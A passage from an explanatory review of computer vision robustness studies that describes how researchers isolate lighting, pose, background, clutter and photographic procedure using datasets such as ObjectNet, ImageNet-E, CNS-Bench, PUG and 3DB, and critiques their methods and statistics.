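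The team switched off automatic exposure, focus and white balance. Automatic exposure would have brightened the picture whenever the light dimmed, partly undoing the change under study. With fixed settings, a researcher can pick two photographs that differ only in lighting. Rotation is harder to isolate because turning the toy also changes which side faces the light.

Borji and colleagues tested AlexNet, a network from 2012. A simple classifier given the activity in one of AlexNet's intermediate layers identified the lighting condition 100 percent of the time, the rotation 77 percent and the camera 62 percent. The tasks differed in difficulty because there were five lighting conditions, eight rotations and eleven cameras, and neighbouring cameras were closer together in angle than neighbouring rotations. The results show that the layer's activity contains information about lighting, but they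 don't show that lighting causes the network to make mistakes.

Another experiment came closer to measuring each factor's importance. The team trained classifiers to tell toy boats from toy tanks, using 275 photographs in which only one setting varied, and tested them on 3,000 ImageNet pictures of real boats and tanks. Accuracy was highest when the camera height varied, next highest when the rotation varied, and lowest when the lighting varied. When all settings but one varied, keeping the camera height constant reduced accuracy most. These results rank the settings by how useful it is to vary them during training, so a factor that ranks low could still cause many errors in a trained classifier.

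After further training on seven kinds of toy, AlexNet classified 99.9 percent of the test pictures correctly, and its two mistakes left few errors to explain. Toys also differ from real vehicles in texture. Without further training of the network, a classifier that learned from toy boats and tanks was right on 97 percent of toy pictures but only 78 percent of pictures of real boats and tanks, so effects measured on the turntable may not hold for full-sized objects.

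### Random instructions in people's homes

ObjectNet combines some of this control with real rooms and household objects. To build it, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph things at home. A phone app randomly assigned each worker one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The app drew a box with labelled faces over the camera's view, and the worker lined the object up with it, usually to within about 20 degrees.

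In ordinary photographs a teapot usually stands upright in a kitchen. Giving workers random instructions about room and pose breaks this link between object, room and pose, which reduces confounding by both recorded and unrecorded factors. But the randomisation was imperfect. Barbu and colleagues discarded about 48 percent of the 95,824 photographs, for reasons such as workers photographing a screen instead of an object. Some objects are also hard to hold in the requested pose, and the workers received no instructions about lighting, clutter or where in the room to put the object.

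The team tested six networks, published between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 kinds of object that also occur in ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same kinds of object. This drop doesn't measure the effect of pose and background alone, because the two collections also show different individual objects, and their photographs were taken with different cameras for different purposes.

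Barbu and colleagues give two arguments that the randomised factors are responsible. One is that further training on ObjectNet pictures helped surprisingly little. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50, on eight pictures per class raised its accuracy from 29 to 39 percent, and 64 pictures per class raised it to 50 percent. On eleven other collections, eight pictures per class had added about 37 percentage points. A simple difference in photographic style is therefore unlikely to be the explanation, but clutter could be, because retraining the last layer wouldn't necessarily teach a network to ignore other objects.

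The other argument is a comparison within ObjectNet. For each class, the team ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, from best to worst, and then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all classes. They did the same for rotations and viewpoints. The gap between best and worst was about 15 percentage points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. The team reasoned that accuracy would be fairly uniform if these factors were irrelevant.

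Ranking the rooms separately for each class inflates the gap between the best and worst rooms. The 113 classes have 164 pictures each on average, or about 41 per room. If the network were right 29 percent of the time in every room, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms. The gap would be smaller for very hard classes (about 7 points at 5 percent accuracy), so chance probably accounts for most of the reported room effect but not necessarily all of it. For the three viewpoints, the same calculation at 29 percent accuracy gives a gap of about 10 points. An analyst could avoid this problem by picking each class's best and worst rooms using half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half.

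Even a correctly measured gap in error rates between rooms would reflect more than the effect of the background. Bathrooms and living rooms have different lamps, surfaces and amounts of clutter, so an instruction to use another room changes all of these together.

### How much of the drop is due to clutter?

Ali Borji objected that Barbu and colleagues had tested networks on pictures of whole rooms, although the networks had been trained mainly on pictures of single objects. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and a fuller analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 ObjectNet pictures and tested six networks on the boxed regions alone. The networks were 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate on these regions than on the whole pictures. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27 to 70 percent.

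Accuracy on the cropped pictures was only 10 to 15 points higher than the accuracy Barbu and colleagues had published for whole pictures. Borji's own results on whole pictures were lower than theirs, possibly because Barbu and colleagues had averaged the networks' answers over several altered copies of each picture. The larger gain over Borji's own results is the better estimate of the effect of cropping, because the same code produced both sets of results. Borji calculates that even a gain of 30 points over the published results would leave accuracy at least 15 points below that on ImageNet.

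The uncontrolled surroundings matter, but some of the gain from cropping may come from the object appearing larger. Removing the surroundings can help by eliminating other objects that a network might correctly name instead of the labelled one. It also removes textures and shapes that might interfere with recognising the labelled object. Barbu and colleagues describe many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. Borji thought they were more cluttered than ImageNet's but had not measured this.

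Another of Borji's experiments partly separates clutter from size. Borji trained three copies of ResNet-18, a small network, to classify ten kinds of object. One copy learned from whole pictures, one from boxed regions, and one from objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. On 300 test pictures, their accuracies were 66.9, 78 and 80.3 percent, respectively. Cropping to the box removed the surroundings and enlarged the object, and accuracy rose 11 points. Cutting along the outline removed the remaining background without enlarging the object further, and accuracy rose about 2 points, which is within the range of chance for 300 pictures. The background inside the box therefore had little measurable effect in this experiment. Blanking out the surroundings outside the box without enlarging the object could measure their effect separately.

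Object detectors also do worse on ObjectNet, even though they don't need cropped pictures. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested a detector on 5,875 ObjectNet pictures. Its average precision was 23.9, compared with 51.2 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The gap is wider for large objects (24.7 against 64.8), so small objects don't explain it. But each ObjectNet picture had only one labelled object, so a second chair that the detector correctly found would count as a false alarm. This may explain part of the drop.

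### The photographic procedure as a hidden factor

Some researchers print existing photographs and photograph the prints under different lamps, so they can use real light and a real camera without collecting thousands of objects. ImageNet-ES-Diverse, for example, contains photographs of 1,000 printed ImageNet pictures, taken in a dark room with many combinations of lighting and camera settings. The lamps illuminate a flat sheet, so they change its brightness without moving the shadows in the printed scene.

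The collection's creators used it to test Lens, a method that chooses the camera's exposure according to how confident the classifier is. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results depend on how the pictures are printed and photographed. They chose 20 of the 1,000 pictures at random and photographed them at five light levels in four set-ups that differed in print size and camera zoom. They also photographed four scale models (a dog, a frog and two cars) under three lighting conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 12 classifiers.

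| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 |
| Scale models, no printing | 62.5 | 51.4 |

With automatic exposure, enlarging the print raised accuracy by 27 to 32 points, while zooming in raised it by 1 to 7. A typical small print was about 2 centimetres wide, compared with 13 for a large one. Zooming in on a small print made the picture about 840 pixels wide, more than the 500 of the digital original, but accuracy was still 25 points lower than with the large print in a wide view. Most of the missing detail was therefore probably lost in printing. Someone who saw only the benchmark's low scores could easily have blamed the lighting or the exposure.

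Lens's large advantage over automatic exposure in the original benchmark disappeared in all the new set-ups. Adjusting the exposure could still help, since accuracy rose to between 79 and 96 percent when Yuan and colleagues chose the best of 27 manual exposures for each picture and classifier. No practical method could be expected to reach this upper limit, because it counts a success whenever the classifier is right at any of the 27 exposures.

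The study doesn't explain why the original benchmark was so difficult. The set-up with small prints and a wide view was meant to resemble it, and the cropped pictures had similar numbers of pixels, but accuracy with automatic exposure was 25 points higher. Yuan and colleagues list four possible causes that they could not isolate:

- The original prints or photographs may have been of lower quality.
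- The camera may have set its exposure for the whole white page, leaving the small printed picture too dark.
- The lighting differed.
- The cameras and lenses differed, along with the software that processes their images.

To test the explanation about exposure, they would have needed the uncropped photographs and the exposure records.

The samples are also small, with only 12 cases per classifier (four models under three lighting conditions), so a single case changes a classifier's accuracy by 8 points. Yuan and colleagues averaged their results over the light levels, so the results show how the procedure changes overall difficulty but not how it changes the effect of dim light.

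### Swapping backgrounds

Researchers can edit a photograph to change the background while keeping the object the same. Xiao and colleagues used the program GrabCut to cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, then pasted them onto other backgrounds. Pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes a fringe of the old background, so comparing the pasted pictures with the originals would mix the effect of the new background with the effect of these flaws.

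The control was a second set of pasted pictures, with backgrounds taken from other pictures of the object's own class. Both sets have the same kinds of edges and fringes, but in the control set the background still suits the object. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
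| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Pasted, background from the object's class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Pasted, background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |

Both networks lose 20 to 21 points between the original pictures and the random backgrounds. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 14 of those points when the new background still matches the object's class, and 6 more when it doesn't. The other network loses 6 points on matching backgrounds and another 14 on random ones. Without the matching backgrounds as a control, the two networks would seem equally dependent on backgrounds. The loss on matching backgrounds comes from more than bad edges, since the lighting and scale of the new background may also be wrong for the object.

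The comparison assumes that pasting does equal damage in both sets. This may not be quite true, because a fish photographed in blue water will have a more visible outline on a road than in other water. A result from Xiao and colleagues suggests that the problem is small. They also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that it had no reason to rely on the background. Its accuracy was 71.3 percent with backgrounds from the object's class and 71.5 percent with random ones. If pasting did much more damage with random backgrounds, this network should have been less accurate on them, unless its training had also taught it to cope with the bad edges.

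The team also removed test pictures by hand if the cut-out missed the object or kept much of the old background. For background-only pictures, they filled the hole left by the object with copies of a strip from the same picture. They avoided software that generates a plausible filling because it might have learned to fill a gap on a flower with an insect, which would reveal the correct label.

A blank or tiled hole can still reveal the size of the missing object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds classified about 23 percent of the background-only pictures correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing, even though it had learned nothing about backgrounds. Object size may therefore explain part of the success of networks trained on backgrounds alone.

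### Editing attributes with a diffusion model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, edited ImageNet photographs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. They wanted to avoid an ambiguity in ObjectNet, where a loss of accuracy may come from the changed pose or background or from a general difference between ObjectNet and ImageNet. They also thought that visible seams in pasted pictures made background swaps hard to interpret.

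They began with 4,352 photographs, mostly of animals, and an outline of the object in each. To change the background, they added noise to the photograph and had a diffusion model remove it, steering the model towards a simpler or more complex texture. At every step they put the original object back, with the matching amount of noise, so that the model could blend it into the new background. To change an object's size, position or direction, they first removed it and used software to fill the gap, then blended the altered object back in. Eleven edits of each photograph gave 47,872 pictures.

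Averaged over the networks tested, a more complex background lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, and shrinking the object to 5 percent of the picture lowered it by 18.3 points. The losses for ResNet-50 show why some of these drops should be measured against something other than the original photograph.

| Edit | Points lost by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Noise added and removed, no intended change | 2.0 |
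| Simpler background | 7.3 |
| More complex background | 13.4 |
| Object shrunk to 5 percent of the picture | 21.3 |
| Object shrunk to 5 percent and moved | 26.5 |
| Object turned within the picture | 25.1 |

The first row is the team's check on the generator. Passing a photograph through it without any intended change lowered most networks' accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points, but CLIP's by 4.9. Li and colleagues reasonably call these drops negligible next to most of the others.

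But this check doesn't show that complexity caused the loss in the third row. Li and colleagues expected objects to be easier to see against simple backgrounds, yet simplifying the background also lowered accuracy, perhaps because it removed helpful context or because the steering introduced errors of its own. Comparing the two edits cancels any effects they share, and leaves a difference between complex and simple backgrounds of 6.1 points for ResNet-50 and between 0.6 and 4.6 points for the other networks.

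The loss for position needs a similar correction. Large objects leave little room for movement, so the team moved only objects that they had already shrunk to 5 percent of the picture. Most of the 26.5-point loss therefore comes from the objects' small size. Moving them added 5.2 points to ResNet-50's loss and between 2.9 and 5.5 points to the losses of the other networks tested. Position is one of the weaker factors, although it would appear to be the most harmful one in the table without this correction.

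### Shadows and lighting in edited pictures

Removing visible seams doesn't make the lighting consistent. If an editor turns a sunlit dog on its side within the picture, the bright strip along its back turns with it and suggests light from the side, while the background still suggests light from above. The dog's original shadow may remain on the ground or disappear when the software fills the gap. So the 25.1-point loss for turned objects may include the effect of contradictory lighting as well as that of orientation.

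Li and colleagues checked how natural their edited pictures were in two ways. The first was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistical features of two sets of pictures. A lower value means the sets are more alike. When the team resized objects, their blending method gave an FID of 32.6, compared with 50.6 for simple pasting. With random backgrounds, ImageNet-E had an FID of 15.6, compared with 35.0 for the background-swapped pictures of Xiao and colleagues. The team also used two programs designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and by this measure too the edited pictures were similar to ordinary ImageNet pictures.

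These measurements describe whole sets of pictures, so they can't show whether a particular dog has a plausible shadow, or whether only the intended attribute changed. The check with added and removed noise is more direct, but it leaves out removing an object and filling the gap. A stricter control would remove the object, fill the gap and put the object back where it was. Any loss of accuracy would then come from the editing, and researchers could subtract it from the losses for moved and resized objects.

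The method also needs an outline of every object, and Li and colleagues found that the generator produced poor pictures of people. These limits kept the collection small. The team chose mostly animals because animals more often appear in nature without messy backgrounds, so the results may not apply to manufactured objects in cluttered rooms.

### Generating the whole picture

A generator can also produce the object and its surroundings together, which avoids pasted edges. Stable Diffusion, a model that creates pictures from written descriptions, generated the *ImageNet-D* (2024) test set this way. Researchers can place objects against many kinds of background by changing the description. The *ImageNet-D* paper criticises cut-and-paste pictures as unrealistic, and its examples do look more natural.

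The generated images have no seams, but there is no original photograph of the same object on its usual background. The generator may change the object's shape or colour along with its surroundings. The creators also looked for images on which vision models fail. Such images help expose weaknesses, but the error rate on them doesn't measure the average effect of changing the background.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, restored the comparison with an unchanged picture. They also started from Stable Diffusion, but trained small sets of adjustments to its internal weights, known as LoRA adapters. There is a separate adapter for each kind of object and each change, such as snow. If θ stands for the generator's weights and Δ for the adjustment, the weights in use are

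θ(s) = θ + s · Δ

where s sets the strength of the change. At s = 0 the generator produces its ordinary picture. With the same starting noise and a larger s, it produces a similar picture with more snow. The team left the adapter off during the early steps of generation, which determine the layout, so that the object would keep its general shape. The benchmark covers 14 changes of style and weather at five strengths, and the team tested more than 40 classifiers on it.

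The gradual scale shows when a classifier begins to fail as well as how often. Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point of a picture as

s* = the smallest s at which the classifier's answer is wrong

Two classifiers may both fail in deep snow, while only one fails in light snow. A test with a single snowy version of each picture could miss this difference. In the benchmark, the ranking of the classifiers varied with the type and strength of the change to the picture.

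The generator introduces errors even before it adds any snow. ResNet-50 recognised only 68 percent of the unchanged pictures generated from ordinary written descriptions. Dünkel and colleagues taught the generator how each class looks in ImageNet, which raised this figure to 74 percent and lowered the FID to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1. About a quarter of the pictures were still misclassified at s = 0, so only the additional errors at higher strengths can count as effects of the change.

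At high strengths the generator may also erase the object, for example by turning a bird into a white mound. If such pictures remain in the test, classifiers will seem more sensitive to snow than they are. Removing every picture in which the object is hard to recognise would understate their sensitivity, because it would also remove fair but difficult examples.

Earlier benchmarks used CLIP to check whether a picture still matched the name of the object. Dünkel and colleagues combined two checks of this kind with two that compare the changed picture with the unchanged one, and removed a picture if at least two of the four checks failed. They tested the filters on pictures that people had labelled:

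| | CLIP filter | Combined filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures without the object that it removed | 90% | 88% |
| Valid pictures that it removed by mistake | 36% | 12% |
| Correct decisions overall | 65% | 88% |

The CLIP filter discarded more than a third of the valid pictures, particularly the difficult ones, which made the drop in ResNet-50's accuracy look too small. With the combined filter, the drop was close to that on pictures that people had approved. None of the four checks uses a network trained on ImageNet, which reduces the risk that the filter favours the classifiers under test. But the combined filter still misses 12 percent of the pictures that no longer contain their object, and these will count as classifier errors.

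Even with a perfect filter, snow would not be a single factor. An adapter learns the difference between, for instance, "bus" and "bus in snow", which includes whatever usually accompanies snow in the generator's training pictures, such as grey light or a rural road. Dünkel and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted the changes to include the side effects that occur in the real world. Their results therefore estimate the effect of typical snowy conditions, and can't separate the effect of the snow on the bus from that of the change in light around it.

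## Rendering a scene and changing one variable

With a renderer, an experimenter can add snow to a scene without changing the lamp, because the scene description lists them separately. An image generator that has learned what snowy pictures look like tends to change the light when it adds snow. However, rendering requires someone to build every object, surface and lamp digitally, and the result may look less like a photograph.

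### What a renderer holds fixed

*PUG* (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, 2023) describes several collections of pictures that researchers at Meta and two institutions in Montreal made with the Unreal Engine, a program for building video games. The researchers load digital objects and surroundings into the engine, then use a short program to set what each picture shows, such as which animal, how large and from which side. Each picture takes about a second to make. One collection, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera directions, for a total of 215,040 pictures.

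Suppose a network recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum. The PUG team concludes that the change of background caused the failure. The conclusion is sound for that elephant seen from that side, because nothing else in the scene description changed. In a collection of photographs, the museum photograph would usually show a different elephant.

The team also trained ResNet-50 on pictures with 50 of the backgrounds and tested it on the other 14. It correctly classified more than 99 percent of its training pictures but only 80 percent of those with new backgrounds, and accuracy fell much further when it trained on only 30 backgrounds. A related collection, PUG: ImageNet, is for testing networks that can already classify images into the ImageNet classes. It varies pose, background, size, texture and lighting, and Galella and colleagues count 724 objects from 151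 classes in it.

Changing one entry in a scene description can still change several things in the picture. Many renderers use a panoramic photograph, which records how much light arrives from each direction, as both the background and the source of light on the object. Replacing a beach with a cellar therefore also darkens the object. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the beach's light and changing only the visible background, but the object will then look wrongly lit for a cellar. Changing both estimates the effect of moving the object to a new place, while changing only the background estimates the effect of what is visible behind it.

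### Five factors, one at a time

The study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the earlier example of a one-factor-at-a-time design, used 54 categories with 50 objects each. The objects came from 3D Warehouse, an online library of digital models, and the backgrounds were photographs of sky, water, cities, homes and grass. Of the roughly 7 million pictures, 1.1 million vary a single factor, 3.1 million vary two, and 2.7 million vary all five.

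The researchers tested eleven networks that others had already trained on large collections of photographs. They first taught the networks the 54 categories in two ways, using pictures of objects in their canonical settings. Finetuning adjusts all of a network's internal weights, while linear evaluation trains only a new last layer. They then tested the networks on objects that had not appeared in training. The table shows how many points of accuracy the networks lost on average when one factor was changed from its canonical value.

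| Factor changed | After finetuning | With only a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| Background | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| Size | 20.2 | 22.7 |
| Position in the picture | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Lighting colour | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The finetuned networks recognised 82.7 percent of objects in canonical pictures, but only about one in three when the pose varied. Changing the pose reduced accuracy the most for all eleven networks. The order of background and size is less certain because it depends on one network, MAE, which was originally trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. MAE lost 44.7 points when the background changed. Without MAE, the average losses for background and size are almost equal, at just under 20 points. Five of the eleven networks lost more from a change of size than from a change of background.

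MAE also affects Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that finetuning made the networks less robust. The average loss over the five factors rose from 19.8 to 20.4 points with finetuning, but if MAE is left out, it falls from 21.0 to 19.4, and only the loss from pose grows noticeably. MAE makes this difference because, with only a new last layer, it classified just 21 percent of canonical pictures correctly and had little accuracy to lose. The finetuned networks were also more accurate on average under every changed factor, for example by about 15 points on new backgrounds.

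Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the networks performed well under changes of position and lighting colour because ordinary data augmentation imitates those changes. Software can shift or tint a training photograph, but it can't easily show the back of the object. This explanation is plausible, but the losses also depend on how far the experimenters varied each factor, and a tinted spotlight may alter a picture less than a rotation that hides the object's front. "Lighting" in this study means only the colour of a spotlight, so the 3-point loss doesn't measure the effect of dim light or light from an unusual direction.

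The team also tested two versions of CLIP without training them on the rendered objects. They had the models match each picture to a phrase such as "a photo of a chair". The original CLIP was right on 30.1 percent of canonical pictures. Its accuracy fell to 16.0 percent with varied poses, 18.4 with varied sizes, 23.6 with varied backgrounds and 28.3 with varied lighting colour. Ibrahim and colleagues call these gaps comparable to those of the other models. The gaps are much smaller in percentage points, but CLIP's accuracy could fall by at most 30.1 points. CLIP kept about half of its accuracy when the pose varied, while the finetuned networks kept about 40 percent of theirs.

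The paper reports no accuracies for the pictures in which two factors vary. When all five factors varied at once in the training pictures, the networks became more robust to most of them, especially pose, but not to lighting colour. That result doesn't show how much accuracy a network trained on canonical pictures loses when all five factors change together.

### Changing what the network learns from

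By controlling the training pictures, researchers can investigate why a network is sensitive to a factor. In another set of experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues varied one factor for some of the training objects and showed the other objects only in their canonical settings. They then tested the networks on new objects with the same factor varied. These are the average accuracies of the eleven finetuned networks, in percent.

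| Training objects shown with variation | Position varied | Background varied | Pose varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 61 | 33 |
| 5% | 45 | 49 | 35 |
| 50% | 74 | 74 | 64 |
| 95% | 80 | 80 | 69 |

Varied training doubled accuracy on unusual poses, but only when many objects were varied. When only 5 percent of the objects were moved around during training, accuracy on new positions fell by about 30 points. Ibrahim and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning the networks learned how those particular objects look in different positions but didn't learn to ignore position in general.

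The losses were larger still when only 27 of the 54 classes varied in training. On average, the finetuned networks lost about 50 points more on the other 27. The gap was about as large even for lighting colour, although networks trained without any variation lose only 3 points when it changes. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't carry over from one class to another unless the two are very similar.

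Another explanation is that coloured light appeared with only 27 classes in the training pictures, so the network learned to treat it as evidence for one of those classes. It would then misclassify objects from the other half when the light changed, which would explain why a normally harmless factor became so harmful. Checking whether the network's wrong answers were mostly among those 27 classes would test this.

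Varying one factor in training also changed robustness to the others. Ibrahim and colleagues measured this by fitting a straight line to each accuracy gap as the share of varied objects increased. In the finetuned networks, varying the objects' size closed the gap for lighting colour slightly faster than the gap for size itself. The gap for pose shrank most slowly when training varied another factor, at only 58 to 62 percent of the rate for the varied factor's own gap.

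These slopes make the benefit look larger than it is. The lines begin with 5 percent of objects varied, where the networks do especially badly, so much of the improvement is recovery from that low point. With half of the objects varied, the gaps for the other factors changed by only 1 to 3 points on average. A gap can also shrink because accuracy on canonical pictures falls. Finetuned CLIP's accuracy on those pictures dropped from 87 to 76 percent as the share of training objects shown in varied positions rose from 5 to 95 percent.

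Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues had earlier used rendered faces to compare missing poses with missing light directions in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017). They created 30 artificial people from a statistical model of 3D face scans. For each person, they varied only the sideways turn of the head, the direction of one lamp and the texture behind the face. They then trained AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper network from 2014, to name the person.

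Networks trained on heads turned by at most 45 degrees did well within that range and much worse beyond it. Leaving light directions out of the training data did far less harm. After training on frontal faces lit from one side only, AlexNet was right on 95.6 percent of pictures with light from all directions, and VGG-16 on 93.7 percent. The simulated lamp cast no hard shadows, which probably made this test easier. Kortylewski and colleagues therefore repeated two experiments with real photographs of 30 people, taken with flashes from different directions. The results followed a similar pattern, though the team presents them as a proof of concept.

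Overall accuracy can hide a weakness like this. In one experiment, an AlexNet trained mostly on nearly frontal faces still scored 99.2 percent across all poses, compared with 99.98 percent for a network trained on every pose equally often. Almost all the extra errors were at extreme head turns.

In the final rendered experiments, the training pictures showed half of the people only with their heads turned left and the other half only with their heads turned right. The training set now included every pose, but the networks were hardly better at recognising a "left" person who turned right than when nobody in the training pictures had turned right. Kortylewski and colleagues conclude that the networks can't separate pose from identity. But as with the 27 varied classes, training encouraged the networks not to separate the two, because head direction showed which half of the group a person belonged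 to.

### Background and zoom in 3DB

Each of these studies needed its own software. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *3DB*, built a general tool for such experiments. The user works through five steps:

1. Load digital objects and surroundings.
2. Choose which properties to vary, such as rotation, zoom or texture, and over what range.
3. Choose how to explore the combinations, for example with a full grid or at random.
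4. Load the network to be tested.
5. Examine the logged results by object, by surroundings or by any of the varied properties.

Leclerc and colleagues demonstrated the tool on ResNet-18 with 16 objects. The network's accuracy varied widely across 20 backgrounds, and was only a fifth as high on a grey pier as in a factory yard. They then placed a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. The network did best with skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities, although people mostly photograph mugs indoors.

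Their explanation is that indoor scenes are more cluttered. The network recognised the mug less often against backgrounds with more edges. But each panorama also lit the mug, and indoor light differs from daylight, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of clutter from that of lighting. The mug was also a poor choice for testing backgrounds, because the network recognised it in only 13.4 percent of simple views on plain white, compared with 42 percent of ImageNet's pictures of mugs.

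Leclerc and colleagues studied zoom and background together by rendering an orange at several zoom levels in front of several backgrounds and averaging the accuracy over random poses. The network usually recognised the orange at double zoom, but it failed in one well-lit mountain landscape. Testing zoom against a single background, or averaging over all of them, could easily have missed this failure. The experiment used only one orange and one network, so it doesn't show how common such combinations of zoom and background are.

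A renderer also lets researchers follow up an unexpected result with a new experiment. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that the network recognised the mug less often when the inside was visible. Because ImageNet's mugs usually contain coffee, the team wrote an extension that filled the digital mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network's prediction stayed the same across all mixtures in only 20.7 percent of the views, and it was most likely to be "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. One person went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

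### Searching for failures

A sweep measures how often the network fails across a range of scenes, while a search is used to find any scene in which it fails. Alcorn and colleagues did both on Inception-v3, a classifier from Google, using 30 digital objects from traffic scenes.

The sweep placed each object at random angles and positions, from close to the camera to far away. Inception-v3 had recognised 83 percent of ordinary views of these objects, but in random poses it recognised the median object only 3.09 percent of the time. That figure is a frequency over the sampled poses, in which buses are upside down as often as upright and are often far away. The error rate on a real road would be much lower.

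Alcorn and colleagues repeated the sweep in bright, medium and dark scenes. For the median object, the largest difference in accuracy between any two light levels was 2.29 percentage points. They rightly conclude that changing the lighting doesn't make the network accurate on unusual poses. But the result doesn't show that lighting is unimportant, because accuracy that is already around 3 percent can hardly fall further.

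In a more informative experiment, the researchers took 100 correctly classified poses of each object, changed one of the six pose values at random and kept the other five. The failure rates below are medians over the objects.

| Value changed | Failure rate | Smallest change that caused a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) | 83% | 8 degrees |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9 degrees |
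| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw (turning like a car at a corner) | 69% | 10 degrees |
| Height in the picture | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |

The middle column describes typical random changes. The last column is based on the smallest change that produced an error when Alcorn and colleagues tried 100 new values from each starting pose. The 8 degrees for pitch therefore doesn't mean that most 8-degree tilts cause errors.

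They also tested whether other networks shared the failures. AlexNet misclassified 99.9 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, but this is weak evidence of a common weakness because AlexNet also misclassified 99.7 percent of random poses of these objects. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10 percent of cases and ResNet-50 did so in 28 percent, which is stronger evidence because there were 999 possible wrong labels.

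Further training on misclassified poses reduced AlexNet's error rate from 99.7 to 6.7 percent on the 30 objects used in that training, but only from 99.8 to 89.2 percent on seven new objects.

Unusual poses are rare in photographs, which might explain these failures. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested whether the failures disappear when a network trains on every pose equally. They rendered about half a million pictures of objects from eleven categories, choosing camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges. They then trained networks on these pictures and searched for failures within the same ranges.

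Each search started from a picture that the network had classified correctly. The program tried a group of scenes with slightly different camera settings, then tried new settings near those that brought the network closest to an error. Other searches changed only the lighting. The table gives the share of starting pictures for which the program found a failure nearby, along with each network's accuracy on random pictures of the training objects.

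| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Failure found by changing the camera | Failure found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For ResNet-18, the average camera change was only 1.8 percent of the available range, and the average lighting change was 6.5 percent. Since the training pictures covered the whole range evenly, a shortage of unusual viewpoints can't explain these failures. They are less surprising given that ResNet-18 already misclassified a quarter of random pictures. Madan and colleagues found no region of camera or lighting settings where its errors were concentrated, so the pictures it classified correctly often had settings similar to those it got wrong.

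The table doesn't show that the camera matters more than the light, because each change is given as a percentage of that variable's own range. Moving the camera by 2 percent of its range may alter the picture more than changing the lamp by 6 percent of its range.

One failure is enough to prove that the network isn't fully robust to the factor that changed. If a small camera movement is the only change and the answer becomes wrong, the movement caused that error relative to the starting scene. This disproves any claim that the network always recognises the object under small camera movements.

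It says very little about how often errors occur. Suppose a network misreads one in every thousand scenes close to a given picture. A search that tries 3,000 of these scenes at random will find at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

If the search were repeated for many pictures, it would find an error for about 95 percent of them, even though the network is right in 99.9 percent of the nearby scenes. A guided search could match that rate with fewer attempts. Estimating how often the network fails requires drawing scenes at random from the conditions it will face.

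A random search that finds no failures still gives some information about how often they occur. If 3,000 random scenes contain no failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.1 percent. An unsuccessful guided search gives no such bound, because all its attempts may have been in the wrong region.

### Do the results hold for real photographs?

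One objection to all of these experiments is that rendered images look artificial. Holding the other variables fixed only partly answers this, because flaws shared by both images in a comparison can still change how much the tested factor matters. Suppose a network's decision margin is 5 for a photographed mug but only 1 for a rendered mug, because the rendered surface looks like plastic. A rotation that reduces the margin by 2 will cause an error on the rendered mug but not on the photographed one.

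Networks clearly respond to some digital objects differently than to photographs of the same things. In simple views on a white background, recognition accuracy for Leclerc and colleagues' digital bowl was only 17.5 percent, compared with 84 percent for ImageNet's pictures of bowls. Accuracy for their digital baseball was 100 percent, compared with 66 percent for photographs of baseballs. Artificial-looking objects may also partly explain CLIP's 30 percent accuracy on canonical pictures in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, though ambiguous category names could contribute.

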